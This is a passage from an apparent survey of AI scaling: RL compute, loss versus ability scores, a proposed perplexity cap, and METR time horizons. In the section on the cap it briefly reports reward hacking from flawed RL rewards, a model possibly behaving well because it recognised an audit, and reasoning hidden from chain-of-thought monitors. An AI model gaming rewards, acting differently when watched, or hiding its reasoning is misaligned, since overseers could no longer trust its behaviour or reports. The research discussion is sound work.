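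The next table applies the formulas to an imaginary model with 30 billion active parameters. Its reinforcement learning consists of 2 million attempts of 5,000 tokens each.

| Use of compute | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Thinking about one question | 5,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Reinforcement learning adds less than 0.1 percent to this model's training compute. On a plot against total FLOP, the model would be in practically the same place before and after reinforcement learning, so any ability it gained from that training would look like a vertical jump.

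The same number of FLOPs also gives the model different feedback in each stage. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for each of 15 trillion tokens, but in reinforcement learning it gets only 2 million rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to write its attempts one token at a time, which leaves chips idle while data arrives from memory, so the same number of operations takes longer. For this reason, researchers often measure reinforcement learning in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run.

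Thinking compute is even harder to add, because a model is trained once but uses thinking compute every time someone asks a question. The imaginary model would have to answer about 9 billion questions before its thinking used as much compute as its pretraining. Its total thinking compute depends on how popular it is and doesn't affect how well it answers any one question. The thinking budget per question does affect that, and a user can often change it, so the same model can be above a threshold at one setting and below it at another. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws were mostly based on the assumption that abilities come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

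### Models with nearly equal loss

Kaplan's December 2026 post contains the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning and thinking time matter. It compares pretraining loss with an ability score, a single number that Anthropic estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. 机器之心 lists the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
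| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not on the same scale. Within OpenAI's series, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without long chains of thought, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

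Anything that o3 can do and GPT-4.5 can't would contradict Du and colleagues' loss-based definition of emergence. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A threshold in loss would then mark the point by which an ability is usually present, and some models would acquire the ability at a higher loss through later training.

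The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of thinking time. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, and their scores include the benefit of doing so, whereas GPT-4o answers more or less directly. The Claude models differ in a similar way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first of the three that could think at length before answering, and it scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor, which had gained 2.9 points over the model before it.

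Measurement error is too small to explain the gaps. Epoch AI, which created the public version of the index, scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, each with an interval of about three points. Anthropic's version roughly agrees with the public one here, although according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the two are not directly comparable because Anthropic's scores rely mostly on internal benchmarks.

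The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a more controlled comparison in its 2025 *Nature* paper, which describes R1-Zero. DeepSeek made this model by applying reinforcement learning directly to an existing base model, so the two have exactly the same pretraining loss by definition. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during the run. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, roughly 4 percent of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining. The chains of thought grew longer as training went on, so even this experiment changed reinforcement learning and thinking time together.

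Loss was an especially poor guide between 2023 and 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later training and the switch to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figures fit this account. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

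In 2026, when pretraining was improving again, loss and ability moved together much more closely. 机器之心 also gives both numbers for Anthropic's recent models, including three that the company has not released.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
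| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order, with a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Loss may not account for the whole rise, because Anthropic's later training was presumably improving over the same months. Fable 5.1, for instance, scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with hardly any change in loss.

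### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated the share of progress that happens outside pretraining from the yearly rise of 6.9 points at a fixed loss (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), mentioned in the previous section. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, which puts this share at 52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress would therefore have continued if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

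The release date in Ivanov's formula stands in for everything that changed over the 18 months in which the models came out, not only reinforcement learning. Developers also learned to train models on the outputs of stronger ones, and may have chosen pretraining text that was more useful for reasoning without lowering the loss on Ivanov's test texts. The effects of loss and date are also hard to separate, because there are only 19 models and newer ones tend to have lower losses. Ivanov reports that changing the method, for example by using only one company's models, can change the estimate noticeably, but 52 percent stays within the error bars.

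The sample contains only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the first step, from GPT-4o to o1, which added 15 points at equal loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models at the leading companies. The result may already be out of date for OpenAI, because Cotra and Denain found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

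### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Pretraining follows power laws that let developers forecast a large run from small ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for an equivalent in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted accuracy on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

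R₀ is the accuracy before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With invented values of 20 percent for R₀ and 60 percent for A, the formula gives:

| Compute | Accuracy if B = 1 | Accuracy if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 24% | 20% |
| C_mid | 40% | 40% |
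| Ten times C_mid | 56% | 60% |

Going from a tenth to nine tenths of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute when B is 1 and 9 times as much when B is 2. A steep curve could therefore look like a jump to a developer who tested the model only a few times during the run.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and correctly forecast the second half. They also found that training recipes differ in their ceilings as well as their efficiency. For instance, calculating the network's final output at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that did best in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in long ones.

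The ceiling is hard to estimate early. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · (C / C_mid)^B

and a high ceiling with a distant midpoint gives the same curve as a low ceiling with a near one. A forecaster has to wait until the curve starts to bend. The fits also leave out the earliest part of each run, and they describe average accuracy on problems like those in training, so they can't say when a model will learn a new kind of task.

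Microsoft AI (2026) describes a similar pattern in its report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. The company tuned its training method for steady log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount to the score. This is compatible with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle when steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. The gains must eventually shrink because the score cannot exceed 100 percent.

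### Abrupt gains

Reinforcement learning can also produce an ability suddenly. Sun and colleagues (2025) showed this with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. On some families of problems, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. During training, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed quickly until the model solved almost every problem. This required special measures, such as a warm-up phase that gave partial credit to programs that passed some of the tests.

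A simplified calculation shows why a long flat stretch is to be expected when only complete success earns a reward. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and training adjusts a single number z, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The average reward is p. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and training moves z in proportion to that same factor. With a suitable unit of time, p therefore grows at the rate

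dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, progress is extremely slow, because successes are rare and each one shifts the odds only slightly. Solving the equation gives these times:

| Starting value of p | Time to reach 10 percent | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 27 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 27 |

The climb takes the same time in each case, but the wait before it is roughly 1/p. On an axis that covers the whole run, a model that starts at 0.01 percent would seem to acquire the ability all at once. Partial credit shortens the wait because it lets the model learn before its first complete success.

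In this calculation, a developer could predict the jump by sampling enough attempts before training to measure p. If p is 0.01 percent, that takes tens of thousands of attempts for each kind of problem. Real training is more complicated because many methods rescale the rewards within each group of attempts. This strengthens the effect of a rare success, but the model still learns nothing from a group with no successes.

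Abrupt gains on single problems are consistent with the smooth curves of Khatri and colleagues, which average over many problems that probably start with different values of p.

### Creating abilities or drawing them out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large, often in the hundreds.

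An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model that has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt will solve about 99 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. A trained model that always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70 percent however many attempts it gets. Training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

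*ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia, reached a different conclusion with longer and more varied training. Its model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed on every attempt. These gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and small or absent on mathematics problems it could already solve. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since Yang Yue and colleagues mostly tested the kinds of mathematics and code that are common in base models' training data.

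Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the base model could solve anything, and reinforcement learning would never create an ability. With one attempt, even a rise in the success rate from 2 to 70 percent looks like a new ability. The claim that the base model already had an ability therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated number of attempts, and that number is itself a measure of thinking compute. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning is to let a model do in one attempt what used to take dozens. For problems like those in DELTA, where thousands of attempts might not produce one success, calling the ability already present makes no practical difference.

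### The proposed common limits

Whether loss captures ability became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It could also signal emergent abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which may carry its own risks.

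The argument about early warning is the weakest of these, because OpenAI identified its published threshold only in hindsight.

Kaplan supports coordination and wants to keep loss as an early warning, but has three objections to using it as the limit. The first follows from the equal-loss comparisons. A cap at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki had conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining. The proposal also mentions other measurements, so the objection is decisive only against a limit based on loss alone. Even that limit might slow progress. If Ivanov's estimate held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

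However, that estimate comes from a period without a cap. Under a cap, companies would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, and ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than before. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. But reinforcement learning on a fixed base model might reach a ceiling like the one Khatri and colleagues found, and nobody knows how high that ceiling would be.

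Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the final product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train directly on next-token prediction. They could also leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. None of this requires an intention to cheat, because customers don't pay for low loss, so a company has little reason to keep it low. A combined ability score is harder to lower artificially, since a company would have to release a worse product or misreport its results. Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity can be gamed, but consider it less gameable than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

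The third objection is that a cap would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of one can teach a model to chase high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

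This is thin evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The comparison also varies the strength of the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, which a cap would change.

Stronger base models also carry a risk, because more of their reasoning could be hidden from developers. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chains of thought, and OpenAI has found that models can do more without a written chain of thought as their pretraining loss falls. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve along with the models they monitor, but gives no measurement of which improves faster.

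Kaplan proposes tracking three measures instead of setting a single cap: a combined ability score after all training is finished, results from tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers. These measures would catch a model like o3 only after the company had trained it, whereas a limit on loss could stop a run before reinforcement learning began. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good but not as good as other pacing proposals, and would include it in a larger set of rules.

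## Task complexity

The measures so far describe a model, its training or its thinking time, whereas task complexity describes the task. A researcher can raise it without training a new model, for example by writing longer sums, and can test one model at every level. Complexity therefore needs its own axis, separate from the one for compute or loss. Plotting ability against both axes gives a surface, with a chance of success for every combination of scale and complexity. The next table shows an invented example.

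| Model | 1-step tasks | 4-step tasks | 16-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| Large | 99.6% | 94% | 50% |

An emergence plot shows a single column of the table, comparing models at one level of task complexity. On 16-step tasks, the ability seems absent in the small model and present in the large one, but on 1-step tasks even the small model succeeds half the time. Each row shows how one model's success rate falls as tasks get harder. The 50 percent entries on the diagonal form a contour line showing the complexity each model can handle half the time.

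Schellaert and colleagues propose estimating such a surface directly. They would collect individual test results, each with a score and descriptions of the system and the question, and train a separate program to predict the score. Averaging its predictions over all the questions in a benchmark would forecast the average score of a system that nobody has built yet. They concede that the forecast still depends on assumptions when a trend has not yet changed direction in the data.

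There are several ways to put a number on complexity.

| Measure | Definition | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | Inferences needed to get from the question to the answer | The task's designer |
| Skills combined | Separate skills that the task needs at once | A list of skills |
| Computational depth | Longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous result | Analysis of the problem |
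| Item difficulty | How badly a reference group does on the question | Test results |
| Human time | How long a skilled person takes | Timed attempts |

### Steps and depth

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) tested four open models on problems with different numbers of steps. Each problem came with documents about a fictional person or organisation, and the model had up to 50 guesses at a target, such as a likely password. In the single-step version, the documents explicitly stated the parts of the answer. In the multi-step version, the model had to link facts from different places in two to four steps, for example a relative's name and that relative's birth year.

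| Model | Active parameters | Single-step | Multi-step | Multi-step, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 87% | 33% | 80% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 12 billion | 87% | 40% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 13 billion | 60% | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 2.4 billion | 33% | 0% | 27% |

LLaMA-3 solved 33 percent of the four-step problems. If a four-step problem were equivalent to four single-step problems, the model would have solved about 56 percent by the exact-match calculation, and a larger share of shorter problems. The models found over 80 percent of the relevant names and dates, so they mostly failed at combining facts. But each percentage comes from only 15 trials, and 33 percent is 5 successes, with a standard error of 12 percentage points.

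Steele and Katz also fitted an S-shaped curve with a threshold at about 50 billion active parameters. They call it highly speculative because it relies on one 70-billion-parameter result from other research. In their own data, the 13-billion-parameter model does worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, so something other than size affects performance.

The last column also shows that the steps a designer counts may not be the ones that limit the model. In that setup, one copy of the model extracted facts, another formed hypotheses, a third wrote guesses, and failed guesses went back for another round. LLaMA-3's score rose from 33 to 80 percent on problems with the same number of steps.

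Computational depth is meant to count only the steps that must happen in order. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine that can do several at once needs only three rounds (four pairs, then two pairs of the results, then the final pair), so the depth is 3. Depth suits transformers because their layers run in sequence. Copying from context, for example, takes two operations in a row, which is why one-layer models barely learned it. A chain of thought gives the model another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, so a fixed number of layers limits depth much more when the model answers immediately than when it writes a long answer. The main drawback is that nobody knows the depth of most real tasks, such as summarising a contract.

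### Combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) measures complexity by the number of skills a task combines. It uses three premises to derive how this number should grow with scale.

The first premise is that understanding any piece of text takes k skills, drawn at random from a long list. To understand that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. The second is that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that a model's average error on them closely tracks its reducible loss. The third is the scaling law, under which increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves the reducible loss.

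Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share θ of texts. These mistakes could all involve one skill, so low average error doesn't guarantee competence at any particular skill. But they can't be concentrated on many skills at once, because every text mixes skills at random. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of skills have mistakes in at most βθ of their texts, provided that

kθ · [αβ ln β + (1 − αβ) ln((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))] > −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)

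where β is greater than 1 and αβ is less than 1. For example, if a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of texts and each text needs 8 skills, then at least 80 percent of skills go wrong in at most 31 percent of the texts that need them.

The same argument extends to pairs of skills. Halving the loss reduces the share of texts with mistakes to 5 percent. If the texts are then joined in pairs, at most 10 percent of the joined texts contain a mistake, and each needs 16 skills, which one can regard as 8 random pairs. These numbers are the same as before, so the guarantee for single skills also holds for pairs.

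| Parameters and text | Compute | Texts with mistakes | Guarantee applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | 10% | Single skills |
| 10 times | 100 times | 5% | Pairs |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 2.5% | Sets of four |
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1.25% | Sets of eight |

The model can't have learned most of these combinations one by one, because 10,000 skills form about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, more than a thousand times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training run. Later in 2023, Arora, Goyal and other researchers published Skill-Mix, a test in which the model must write a short text that combines k randomly chosen skills on a random topic. A list of 100 skills has 75 million sets of five, so the required text is unlikely to be in the training data. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which supports the claim that models combine skills in new ways, though it doesn't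 test the predicted rate of growth.

The first premise is the least realistic. Real skills cluster. Algebra, for example, usually comes with arithmetic and seldom with irony. Arora and Goyal allow for several clusters of text, but their theory then can't predict how fast a model improves within each one. In the example, the guarantee also exempts up to 20 percent of skills, which could include one that a forecaster worries about. The guarantee is a lower bound on average competence and contains no jump, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) reaches a different result by assuming that advanced skills build on basic ones. In this theory, a model can do a task once every pair of skills the task requires is connected in a network of learned skills, and such connections appear in a sharp transition.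 Whether combining skills produces a jump therefore depends on the theory's assumptions about how skills combine.

### Easy and hard questions

Unlike step and skill counts, which come from an analysis of the task, item difficulty comes from test results, so it also works for questions that nobody can break into steps. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used item difficulty to study the flat part of an emergence curve. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by how well the models below the threshold had done on them.

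Each answer's score was a Brier score based only on the probability of the correct option, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose as compute grew. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. The invented numbers below show how these trends can cancel each other out.

| Model | Probability of correct option, easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
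|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Largest | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average stays at the chance level for four options until both groups improve together, so a flat average can hide large, opposing changes in the two groups. Wu and Lo found such opposing trends on six sets of questions, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. On MMLU and arithmetic, the average still rose sharply on their continuous score, so partial credit alone did not remove the jump.

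One hard question, which asks in which direction heat does *not* flow, shows why scores might fall at first. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "not", and 0.18 to the correct one. They had apparently learned enough physics to favor the wrong option but could not handle the negation. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to the double descent that Nakkiran and colleagues found in image classifiers. This explanation is less convincing because that finding concerns networks that can only just fit their training examples.

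Using the small models' results to define difficulty also creates a bias. The hard group contains questions on which those models did badly, partly by chance or because of quirks they share. Larger models, which played no part in the sorting, would probably do somewhat better on that group even if they were no more capable. This could explain some of the upturn on hard questions, but not why scores on easy questions rise at about the same point.

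Wu and Lo use the pattern to forecast jumps. They fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold, then average the two curves and convert the result to accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this method predicted the rise better than an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy. But the test was retrospective, since they located each threshold by eye on the complete curve and chose the shapes of the fitted curves after seeing how easy and hard questions behaved.

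### METR's time horizon

Human working time is the best-known measure of task complexity. METR's *time horizon* is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It is the 50 percent contour of the ability surface. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

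METR first has skilled professionals attempt each task under much the same conditions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the task counts as √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes long. Each model then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR finally fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success p on tasks of length t:

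ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is h = 2^(α/β). The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two points imply β = 0.565. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed on 66 percent of 1-hour tasks and 26 percent of 8-hour tasks, and its horizon at 99 percent success would be about 30 seconds.

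The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The paper also doesn't treat a job as long if it splits into independent parts, so a thousand 1-hour mathematics problems count as a 1-hour task done a thousand times.

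The curve can be used to test the simplest link between human time and step count, in which every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. Success would then halve each time a task grew longer by the model's 50 percent horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines this idea using METR's data. A constant risk would put GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The rule probably fails because tasks of equal length differ too much in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

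### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with 228 tasks, kept the long-run doubling time at 196 days but found doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how a forecast based on the trend soon looked too low. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier.

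By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set. If a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate where the logistic curve crosses 50 percent.

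In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

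### From a steady trend to a jump

A steady trend in the horizon can look like a jump to someone who tests only one length of task. If all models share the slope β, the logistic curve becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

When h doubles at regular intervals, log₂ h rises in a straight line, and so do the log-odds of success. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero, then climbing, then leveling off. Changing the task length t moves the curve earlier or later without altering its shape. The last two columns of the next table apply GPT-5's slope of 0.565 to the updated horizons, using Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6.

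| Model | Horizon | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 23% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 76% | 16% |
| o3 | 2 hours | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 90% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 92% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 96% | 58% |

The ability to do 8-hour tasks seems nearly absent in GPT-4 and is present in Opus 4.6. If having the ability means succeeding more than half the time, it appears between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But for tasks of any one length, the success rate takes almost eight doublings of the time horizon to rise from 10 to 90 percent, or about 2.8 years at 131 days per doubling. This is too slow to count as a jump unless the releases being compared are far apart.

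The change can be much more abrupt on a single task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when the same AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time. That figure would be about 60 percent if attempts were independent and followed the fitted curve. So a model usually succeeds or fails consistently on a given task, and only the average over tasks rises slowly.

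METR's chart plots horizons against release dates, so it isn't strictly an emergence plot. The same algebra would hold for compute if the horizon grew as a power of compute. A forecaster could then measure the horizons of several small models on short tasks and estimate when a larger model would manage long tasks, even if every small model had failed all of them. This would undermine the prediction claim for those tasks, provided that human time relates to difficulty in the same way for longer tasks.

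### Does an hour always mean the same thing?

Nguyen and Fithian tested that condition by replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to 26 AIs' results on METR's tasks. The curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did.

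They also plotted success at fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours, where each curve is one slice of the ability surface. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincide, so a model's time horizon can jump from 4 to 15 minutes while its success rates barely change. This jump comes from the units used to measure complexity. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, at task lengths beyond those METR has tested.

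The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the ratios between models and the doubling time don't change. An error that grew with task length would affect the trend. This could happen if METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test it without more data.

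A larger difficulty is that an hour of software work may not be comparable with an hour of other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons at any given date. For video understanding, the time a task takes humans was only weakly related to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study with a similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

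Even in research and software, real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear criterion for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates were converted from a general ability score, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Shorter horizons on real work are consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

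### Tasks that are short for people but hard for models

Models fail at some tasks that take people only seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples. Other tasks take people a very long time but are quick for AI. METR mentions searching for a detail in 10 million words of text, which would take a person about 670 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The next table shows how each measure would rank one task of each kind.

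| Measure | Judging whether a stack of blocks will fall | Finding one fact in 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | Low, so wrongly easy | Low or enormous, depending on whether each page is a step |
| Skills combined | Low, so wrongly easy | Low, so rightly easy |
| Computational depth | Unknown | Low, so rightly easy |
| Item difficulty, measured on AI | High, so rightly hard | Low, so rightly easy |
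| Human time | Seconds, so wrongly easy | 670 hours, so wrongly hard |

METR excludes work that people could divide among themselves, which roughly corrects for computational depth. It has no similar rule for tasks such as judging stacks of blocks, which people do quickly because evolution and years of experience have prepared them. The measured time doesn't include that preparation.

Item difficulty gets both cases right, but only because it is calculated from AI results. Forecasters can't use it to judge how hard a new task will be before any model has tried it, and the ranking may change as models improve. METR can measure human time before a model exists, but timing people is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) looks for a way to predict human times from models' performance without a new human study for every benchmark. Such predictions would be cheaper, but they would lose some of the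 independence from AI results that makes human time useful, because a task that is unusually hard for models would tend to get too long an estimate.

Work that depends on judgement is a harder case, because even people may disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a program can't easily check the answer. As a result, two tasks that take a person equally long may become possible for AI at very different times.

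## Models of skill learning with a threshold on each axis

For some artificial problems, researchers can calculate how much compute or data a network needs to learn a skill, because they choose which skills it has to learn and how often each one comes up in training. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, and those times can't be used to calculate how much compute or data a network will need for it. The calculations for artificial problems explain why a skill might appear suddenly, and at what value of each scale measure. They apply to large language models only to the extent that real abilities behave like the artificial ones.

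### Sparse parity

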